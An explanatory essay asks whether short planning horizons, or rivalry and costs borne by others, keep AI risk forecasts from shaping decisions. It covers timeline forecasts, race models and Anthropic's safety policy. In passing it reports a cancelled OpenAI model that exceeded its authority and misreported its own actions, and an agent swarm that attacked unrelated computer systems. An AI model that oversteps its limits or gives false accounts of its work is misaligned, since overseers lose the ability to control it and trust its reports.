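# Do short planning horizons keep long-range AI risk forecasts from affecting decisions?

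## What the forecasts cover and when AI companies and governments decide

Long-range forecasts of AI risk are dated or probabilistic statements about what AI systems will be able to do, or what harm they may cause, at some time beyond an organisation's next decision. Researchers, forecasting institutes and employees of AI companies publish these forecasts, which range from about a year ahead to the end of the century. The companies that build the most capable systems work on shorter cycles, releasing a new model every few weeks or months, preparing accounts every quarter and raising money when they need it. Governments legislate between elections. Many people who worry about AI suspect that these shorter cycles explain why the forecasts seem to change so few decisions, but other causes could produce the same behaviour.

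OpenAI's cancellation of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the difficulty. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported had fallen short on safety. The company's annual developer conference was a day away, according to *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope of its authority and the other on reporting the actions it had taken, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

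In the same month, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). That forecast would support the cancellation, but none of the reported reasons for cancelling depends on it, and the outcome alone does not show how much weight the forecast had. A manager who had never heard of the forecast and cared only about the next quarter might well cancel the launch of a product that misreports its own work to customers. If OpenAI had gone ahead with the launch, that would not have proved indifference to the next decade either, since its managers might have judged that this particular model added nothing to the danger.

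### Dates, probabilities and scenarios

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one of the shortest-range forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, about thirteen months after the forecast was published.

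Other forecasts put the date decades away. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave 2050 as their median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. They gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, if it arrives at all. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 arises because the forecasts are for different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also note that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data,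 often reach very different conclusions.

These dates also change, so anyone planning around them has to expect revisions. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after three months of new evidence.

A probability estimate gives the chance that a specified event will happen by a specified date. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within a five-year period. Its paper *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios. If AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers, the median probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by then matches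 or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

Forecasts of harm depend on how the harm is defined, as much as forecasts of AGI dates depend on how AGI is defined. The same experts gave a 62% probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Someone who hears only "experts expect a catastrophe" could take it to mean any of these forecasts or Hubinger's.

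Scenarios tell a connected story about how events might unfold. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a best guess, aiming for predictive accuracy. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030 without that action, so 2040 is not the group's expected date.

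Sarma and colleagues want planners to use all forecasts somewhat as they use scenarios. Defence ministries prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because one is plausible and would have severe consequences. Used this way, a forecast can change a decision even when nobody trusts its exact number.

### How often the decisions come round

A *decision cycle* is the interval at which an organisation makes or revisits a given kind of decision. OpenAI's releases in 2026 show how short it can be. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a preview that it had limited to trusted partners at the US government's request. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, two more GPT-6 models came later that month, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-6.1 Astra for October.

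Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's published safety framework, which sets out which risks it assesses and what it does about them. Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

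AI companies raise money and secure computing power on other schedules. Anthropic announced funding rounds in March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026. In November 2025, OpenAI signed a seven-year agreement with Amazon Web Services for computing power. The US Constitution and the Treaty on European Union set the length of legislators' terms in office.

| Decision | Length of the cycle or commitment | Basis |
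|---|---|---|
| Model release | A few weeks to about two months (OpenAI, July–October 2026) | Hiscott and colleagues; Gangwar |
| Risk report | 3–6 months, with some updates due within 30 days | Anthropic |
| Company accounts | 3 months | Definition of a quarter |
| Funding round | No fixed interval; 5–6 months between the three Anthropic rounds | Company announcements |
| Computing contract | Often several years; 7 in OpenAI's agreement with Amazon | Company announcement |
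| US elected office | 2 years (House), 4 (president), 6 (Senate) | US Constitution |
| European Parliament | 5 years | Treaty on European Union |

Whether a forecast counts as long-range depends on who is deciding. For a product manager in late 2026, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is many releases away. But it falls within the term of the House of Representatives elected in November 2026, which runs until January 2029. If Lifland and colleagues are right, there is almost no mismatch left between the forecast and the election cycle, at least for legislators at the start of a term. If AGI comes in 2050, about a dozen House elections will come first.

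Companies can release models often while working on long projects, so the table alone does not show a *planning horizon*, meaning how far ahead a decision-maker considers consequences. At the start of December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and moved staff onto ChatGPT, delaying work on AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). GPT-5.2 came out within a fortnight. An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the "code red" memo had helped but had not determined the week of release, that the company had worked on the model for many months, and that outside customers had been testing it for several weeks. The executive had an obvious interest in giving that account. Still, a company that commits to seven years of computing power is looking further ahead than its next model, at least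 where its own revenue is concerned.

A short cycle can even help a forecast affect decisions, because the next chance to act on it comes sooner. Anthropic issued the second version of its safety framework in October 2024, thirteen months after the first. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, it issued five versions. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. Frequent revisions would help with that problem, provided they follow the evidence about risk.

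### Short-termism and three related ideas

*Short-termism* here means giving up larger long-run value for smaller near-term gains, judged by the organisation's own aims. For example, a company is short-termist if it drops a research project that would have earned it $10 million in five years so that it can report $2 million more profit now. A company that ignores an outcome it never cared about is not short-termist in this sense, although people often use the word for any neglect of the future.

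The *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which a person or organisation reduces a future gain or loss when comparing it with one today. At 5% a year, $105 due next year counts the same as $100 now. Some discounting is prudent because money in hand can earn interest, so a positive rate doesn't prove short-termism.

An *external cost* is a loss that falls on people other than the decision-maker. When a factory pollutes a river, fishermen downstream bear the loss, and the factory's owner may plan fifty years ahead without considering it.

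*Time inconsistency* means making a plan that one will want to abandon when the time comes to carry it out. An AI developer might correctly foresee a risk and sincerely promise to stop training if a model passes some danger threshold, but then prefer to continue once the model is built and customers are waiting.

### Four ways a forecast fails to change a choice

A forecast may fail to affect a decision because it never reaches the person deciding. This explanation is weak for the leading AI companies. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The explanation is more plausible for a legislator with dozens of other subjects to follow.

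A decision-maker may see a forecast and not believe it. One group of specialists expects a superhuman AI researcher next year, while a panel of experts places AGI around mid-century, so doubting any particular forecast is easy and may be reasonable.

A decision-maker may also believe the forecast but give the harm little weight because it comes late. A chief executive who expects to leave in three years, and whose pay depends on this year's revenue, could accept Hubinger's figure and still see the risk over most of the decade as a successor's responsibility.

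Finally, a decision-maker can believe the forecast and give enough weight to the future, but still decide against acting on the forecast because another consideration matters more. Anthropic writes, of its own policy, that it cannot commit unilaterally to its recommendations for the whole industry, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay as needed if it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, so by its account the decision depends on the position of competitors. A forecast may also fail to affect a decision because it gives no reason to prefer one option over another. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance, and they count this among the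 reasons why decision-makers have underused forecasts.

The *horizon effect* is the part of a choice that would change if the same person, with the same beliefs and the same share of the losses, had to answer for later results. For example, suppose an executive can delay a model's release for three months of safety work, but doing so would cost her $1 million of this year's bonus. She believes the work would lower the chance of a disaster ten years from now by one percentage point, and the disaster would cost her $200 million. Without discounting, the delay reduces her expected loss by $2 million. That is more than the bonus she would give up, so she would delay the release if she had to answer for the next ten years, but not if she had to answer only for this year.

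If she instead thinks the work lowers the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the delay is worth $200,000 and she releases the model under either arrangement. The same happens if she keeps her original belief but bears only $20 million of the loss, with the public bearing the rest. If she expects a competitor to cause the same disaster anyway, the delay is worth nothing to her at any horizon. An outsider can't tell from the release which of these reasons led to it.

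For this reason, the horizon effect is clearly present only when someone believes a forecast but discounts it. It may also contribute to the other failures. An official who answers only for this year has little reason to read a forecast for 2050 or check whether it is sound, so a short horizon can show up as ignorance or disbelief. A company that cares mainly about next quarter's sales could also publish the same argument about competitors that Anthropic did. Showing a horizon effect in such cases requires comparing decisions with different horizons but the same beliefs and losses, and real decisions seldom allow that comparison.

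A short planning horizon can exclude almost all of the forecast risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports four leading AI models' forecasts of the probability that AI will be the proximate cause of the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity. The median forecast was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Someone who accepted these forecasts but was responsible only for the coming year would take into account less than a thousandth of the probability forecast through 2100.

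Some people see short planning horizons as the main obstacle and think decision-makers would act on the forecasts if their pay, budgets or re-election depended on later results. Others blame rivalry and external costs, arguing that even a far-sighted company would press ahead as long as its competitors did and other people bore most of the loss. Sceptics of the forecasts think decision-makers are mostly right to give them little weight, however far ahead they plan.

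## The view that short planning horizons are the main obstacle

The best-known statement of this view concerns climate change. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, made it in *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (Carney, 2015), a speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London on 29 September 2015. He asked why people were not doing more about a danger that scientists had described with high confidence. Environmental economists often explain such inaction by the "tragedy of the commons", in which people overuse a shared resource because each gains from using it while everyone shares the damage. Carney thought climate change had a different problem, because its catastrophic effects would come beyond the period most decision-makers consider, leaving a cost that "the current generation has no direct incentive to fix".

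Carney said the dangers of climate change lie beyond the business cycle, the political cycle and the horizon of technical authorities such as central banks, whose mandates limit how far they can look. Central banks look two to three years ahead when setting monetary policy and about a decade ahead, to the outer edge of the credit cycle, when protecting financial stability. A loss due in thirty years therefore falls outside the job of the chief executive, the minister and the central banker. Each can do that job well by its own standards and leave the loss to a successor. Waiting until the loss comes within someone's horizon raises costs, because warming depends on accumulated emissions and early cuts are cheaper than late ones. Carney warned that once climate change became a defining issue for financial stability, "it may already be too late". He repeated the argument in *A New Horizon* (2019).

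Carney's audience of insurers was a partial exception. He had found them to be among the most determined advocates of early action, and they were already paying for the damage. Insured losses from weather, adjusted for inflation, had risen from about $10 billion a year in the 1980s to about $50 billion a year in the decade before the speech. This fits the view that people attend to a danger once it affects this year's accounts. But insurers, unlike most companies, have to pay for the damage, so their example does not show whether other companies neglect the danger because it is distant or because the losses fall on someone else. Carney's remark about future generations is ambiguous in the same way, since their losses are both distant and someone else's.

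### Why governments neglect dangers they know about

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill write in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021) that elected officials usually look two to five years ahead. They sort the causes of political short-termism into three groups.

*Epistemic* causes are gaps in knowledge that would stop even a well-meaning official from planning ahead. John and MacAskill regard some of the resulting discounting as rational, since an uncertain benefit is worth less than a certain one. They think some of it is a mistake, because people respond more strongly to vivid risks than to abstract trends and rely on the recent past, which is easier to observe than the future. When the new coronavirus appeared, for example, officials may have assumed that it would behave like SARS and MERS, when they could have worked out the danger from its own rates of spread and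 death.

*Motivational* causes would stop even a well-informed official from acting on long-range forecasts. People are impatient, and they favour themselves, their friends and their communities, all of whom are alive now.

*Institutional* causes hinder even officials who have the knowledge and will to act. Elections reward politicians for benefits that voters can see soon, and budget forecasts often cover only a few years. Politicians also depend on companies with short time frames. Governments face a problem of time inconsistency as well. They can rarely bind their successors, so people distrust promises of distant benefits and resist paying for them now.

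This classification covers much more than the horizon effect. Better information would help with the epistemic causes even if officials' terms stayed the same. John and MacAskill also count collective action failures among the institutional causes, and people who blame rivalry for the neglect of AI risk would cite those failures as support for their own view. John and MacAskill conclude that short-termism has many causes and needs several kinds of reform.

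Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who study decision-making in organisations, call a disaster a *predictable surprise* if it catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. The leaders need not have known the details. Bazerman gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006). The US government knew that terrorists had hijacked an Air France plane in 1994 and tried to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. It also knew of a failed plot in 1995 to hijack eleven American airliners, and a commission under Vice-President Al Gore had pointed out lax airport screening. Bazerman estimates that sealing the cockpit doors of every airliner flying in the United States would have cost about $1 billion.

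To prevent such a disaster, leaders have to recognise the threat, give it priority and mobilise resources against it. Bazerman thinks that climate policy in the United States failed mainly at the second step, because shorter-term concerns came first and industries lobbied against action. He adds that leaders seldom earn rewards for preventing a disaster that the public did not know was possible. A longer term of office would not fully solve that problem, since the public cannot see a disaster that never happened, however much time passes.

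Surprises are easier to call predictable afterwards, when everyone knows which warnings were right. The September 2001 example leaves out the warnings that came to nothing, but leaders had to choose among all the warnings. Climate change is a stronger example because Bazerman made his case before most of the expected damage had occurred.

Bazerman also warns that most people who ask why leaders fail to act settle on a single explanation, which he considers a serious error. His list includes excessive discounting of the future, but also over-optimism, self-serving ideas of fairness, attachment to the status quo and the influence of lobbyists. Like John and MacAskill, he therefore gives clearer support to the claim that short horizons matter than to the claim that they are the main obstacle.

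### The argument applied to AI companies

For AI companies, the argument runs as follows:

1. Releasing a model brings in revenue, users and publicity within weeks or months, and managers can count them.
2. The severe harms in the forecasts would come years later, if at all, and nobody could say with confidence how much a single release had contributed.
3. Pay, promotion and new investment depend largely on results that people can already see.
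4. By the time any harm occurs, the people who approved the release may have sold their shares, retired or moved to another company.
5. A manager who believes the forecasts can therefore still gain by releasing now, even if waiting would be better for the company over twenty years.

The fifth step makes this an argument about short-termism, because the manager's choice is bad for the company as well as for the public.

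The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports the first two steps with economic theory. Companies tend to invest too little in preventing harm when the consequences of their actions are far off, and uncertainty about the harm makes it hard to work out the right amount. The report also notes that releasing a risky model could damage users' trust and the company's reputation, so a long-term business view might favour more safety than short-term competition does. However, it acknowledges a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is AI-generated intimate imagery of people who did not consent to it. The victims suffer the harm whether it comes early or late, so delay is only part of the problem.

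Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks managers at the leading AI companies are likely to put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. He observes that frequent accidents make it harder for companies to discount the future, because the losses keep arriving, whereas AI catastrophes are still uncertain future events. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours a carefully designed requirement to insure against them. If the insurer prices the risk correctly, a possible loss in ten years becomes a premium due this year, which even a short-sighted manager would notice. Compulsory insurance can also make a company pay for damage beyond its assets, which victims would otherwise bear. If companies became more careful after buying insurance, the reason could be either that they pay sooner or that they pay for more of the damage.

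Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, makes the charge more bluntly. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, Rogelberg (2026) reports him as saying that, for the companies' owners, the research is driven by "short-term profits". Researchers, he says, pursue problems that interest them rather than starting from the question of humanity's future. Hinton knows the industry well, but he is judging motives and offers no comparison of decisions to support his view. His two explanations also call for different remedies. Paying owners by later results might change what they do, but it would do less to influence a researcher who is absorbed in the problem at hand.

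In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Within the same fortnight, both released new flagship models and filed to go public, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026). Companies that understood a distant danger but gave more weight to this year's revenue would behave this way. So would companies that were willing to slow down only if everyone else did, and this second motive would also explain why they called for a global slowdown.

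Companies that buy AI are a cleaner example. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that a company replacing its staff with AI sees the savings almost at once, while the harm builds up more slowly as experienced people leave and fewer beginners learn the work. This can happen even when managers act in good faith, because the AI's output looks like proof that the company can still do everything it did before. Much of the eventual harm falls on the company itself, so a manager who ignores it is short-termist even if nobody outside suffers. Rohde explains how this can happen but does not measure how often it does.

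### Far-sighted about profit, short-sighted about risk

The main objection is that AI companies can look ahead, as their long computing contracts show. *Wetware's Default*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames the industry's recklessness on finite careers, quarterly reports and election cycles, citing the $392 billion that eleven cloud providers were expected to invest in 2025. But spending on that scale suggests long planning horizons, since companies don't build data centres for this quarter's profit. A company that can wait years for revenue should also be able to consider a disaster that might happen over the same period.

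Defenders of the view can reply that one organisation may use different planning horizons for different decisions. Bazerman describes a leading American university that did not choose the products that would have been cheapest in the long run when it renovated its buildings. The construction project had a fixed capital budget, so its managers saved money at the start and left the university with higher energy bills. They passed up returns that the university's financial office would have been delighted to earn on its endowment. The university planned further ahead when investing than when building because different people were responsible for the two budgets. Harvard addressed this kind of problem by setting up a central account to pay for worthwhile projects that its colleges might overlook under short-term budget pressure.

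An AI company could develop a similar split, with finance staff planning computing capacity five years ahead while release managers are responsible for this month's launch. The stock market can widen the gap. If investors expect large profits in 2035, the share price rises today, and an executive who sells shares now is paid for those profits in advance. A possible disaster in 2035 could also lower today's price, but only if investors believed it could happen and expected the company to bear the loss.

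One weakness of the comparison with the university is that the university paid the higher energy bills itself, whereas an AI company's owner would keep the profits and other people would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe. Even an owner with perfect foresight might therefore invest heavily in computing and little in safety. A large computing budget and a small safety budget would not show that the company used different planning horizons for the two.

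Companies' choices of safety research topics are also hard to interpret as evidence about their planning horizons. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six universities. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use. The researchers attribute the shift to commercial pressure and concern about existential risk. Companies that ignored distant dangers might be expected to work mostly on harms that customers suffer now. But alignment work can also make the next product more useful, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies may avoid studying or publicising problems with products on the market because the findings could hurt sales or invite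 regulation.

Better evidence would come from gains and losses that fall on the same company at the same time. Suppose a company expects a model to bring in $10 million in 2032 and cost it $10 million in legal damages that year, and is equally confident in both figures. If its managers count the revenue when they approve the release but leave out the damages because they seem too distant to matter, they have a longer horizon for gains than for risks. Internal forecasts and board papers could reveal this difference. A comparison of two managers with the same information and number of shares could also reveal it, if one can sell next year and the other has to wait until 2032.

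### What the view predicts

If short horizons are the main obstacle, delaying executives' rewards should change safety decisions even when competition stays the same. Suppose a company makes its executives wait ten years before they can sell the shares they receive as pay, and takes the shares back if one of its models causes serious harm in that time. Its rivals carry on as before, and nobody's beliefs about the risk change. If the view is right, the executives should test models for longer, delay more releases and spend more on precautions that take several years to bring benefits. Their treatment of a danger expected in 2050 should change little, because it would still lie beyond the ten years.

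Competition need not cancel this effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival AI companies whose profits rise with their own capabilities and fall with their competitor's. If capabilities run too far ahead of safety, the companies risk a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. In the model, the threat of a future race can give both companies a reason to hold back now. This threat works only on a company that cares about its later profits, so longer horizons could make restraint easier to sustain even with the same number of rivals. But longer horizons could also encourage racing by making a lasting lead more valuable. The prediction is therefore firmest when the later reward depends on avoiding harm, and weaker when executives merely have to hold their shares for longer.

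The view also predicts that shorter horizons will make companies less careful. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may provide some evidence, although a listing changes much else about a company. Critics expect the listing to test Anthropic's commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

If this view is right, forecasts should gain influence as their dates approach, even without changes to pay or elections. The heads of the leading AI companies, who in 2025 were predicting AGI within five years, could reasonably expect to still be in charge by then. If short horizons are holding them back, they should already be acting more cautiously than they would if they expected AGI in 2050. If they would make the same decisions with either date, the obstacle must be something else.

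## The view that rivalry and costs borne by others matter more

The head of an AI company may expect AGI within five years, expect to be in charge when it arrives, and believe it could kill a great many people, yet keep building it. If her company stops and its competitors don't, it loses its market position and someone else builds the dangerous system a few months later. Tying her pay to results in 2036 would not change her decision, because she thinks the catastrophe is about as likely whether she stops or not.

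Carney contrasted climate change with the tragedy of the commons. People who blame rivalry think AI risk is a fairly ordinary example of that tragedy, because each developer keeps the benefits of moving faster while everyone shares the added danger.

The argument combines rivalry with external costs, though each can occur without the other. Rivalry reduces what a company can achieve by stopping alone. External costs mean that a company would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, since it can lose no more than it owns, however many people die. A developer with no competitors might still take risks whose victims would mostly be strangers. Companies might also race towards a disaster that would ruin them all, and the best-known model of an AI race describes that situation.

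### A race in which nobody is impatient

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

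A team receives 1 if it builds an AI that works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds an AI that works, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54 (0.595 × 0.9). The other team has the same reason to cut, and after that each can gain by cutting a little further. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, the Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own level. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all races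 end in disaster, so the expected payoff has dropped to 0.25. Both teams would be better off with complete safety, but neither can bring that about alone.

To derive the general result, suppose one of n teams cuts safety by a further small amount, ε. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the probability of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore zero if µ is at least en, and otherwise 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of rivals and with enmity.

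That formula applies when teams know nobody's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. With µ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
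| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, which has a value of 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and so accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

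Extra rivals occasionally make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability and µ is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. Less enmity always lowers the risk. For five teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own, halving enmity (e) lowers the risk in the table from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

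None of these results depends on impatience, because the payoffs contain no discount rate. If success and disaster would come at the same date, discounting would shrink both by the same proportion, so patient and impatient teams would choose the same level of safety. If profits came first and the disaster decades later, impatience would make the teams even less careful, but patient teams would still race. The results don't depend on costs borne by others either, since the teams suffer the disaster themselves.

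The model shows only that rivalry can be enough to cause the problem. Its teams race once and the winner takes everything, whereas AI companies release one system after another and can respond to what their rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies compete repeatedly, and concern for later profits can sustain restraint. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down, but some precautions, such as training an AI system to report its own actions accurately, make a product easier to sell.

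### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has openly given rivalry as a reason for withdrawing a safety promise. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such framework from an AI company. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready.

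Under the original promise, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened this exception. If another developer was on course to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own and would then argue for regulation to the US government. Its restraint therefore already depended on what its rivals did, although many readers thought the promise was binding.

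In version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause. It divided its safeguards into those it would adopt whatever other companies did and those it recommended for the whole industry. It kept all its existing protections, including those against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. But it now listed security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model only among the recommendations. Anthropic also dropped its plan that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

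In exchange, Anthropic added regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public but non-binding goals. It also promised a serious effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, if it could do so at a similar cost.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. If it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards. It cited a RAND report that found the strictest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

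Rivalry was only part of the explanation. Anthropic also wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not argue strongly that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. This uncertainty would make a pause hard to justify even for a company with no competitors.

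Williams and Freund initially viewed the change rather negatively. They thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also said that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that it might have led others to act. The race model leaves out this effect. They doubted that a risk report would have the same effect if Anthropic admitted unacceptable risk in it and then justified going ahead.

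They later became more favourable. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. They argued that if Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to understate how much danger its own models added.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, but the July 2026 version keeps the argument about competitors and the promise to delay if Anthropic is clearly in the lead. In the race model, too, a leader whose capabilities are public can take more care as its lead grows. But Anthropic may rarely have to keep this promise. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

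### Proposals to slow everyone down

If rivalry puts a company that restrains itself at too great a disadvantage, the obvious remedy is a rule that covers all companies. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

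Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. By the summer of 2026, AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

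He proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for anyone else. The second was to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress for companies in democratic countries, which would need some government support. The third was coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

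A danger six to twelve months away falls within almost any executive's planning horizon. If distance in time were the only obstacle to acting on it, an executive who believed in the danger should have been willing to slow down alone. Amodei instead made most of his plan depend on other companies and governments.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and, more broadly, pace the development of the most advanced models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and letting the government block training or releases. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because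 authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard that states can exceed.

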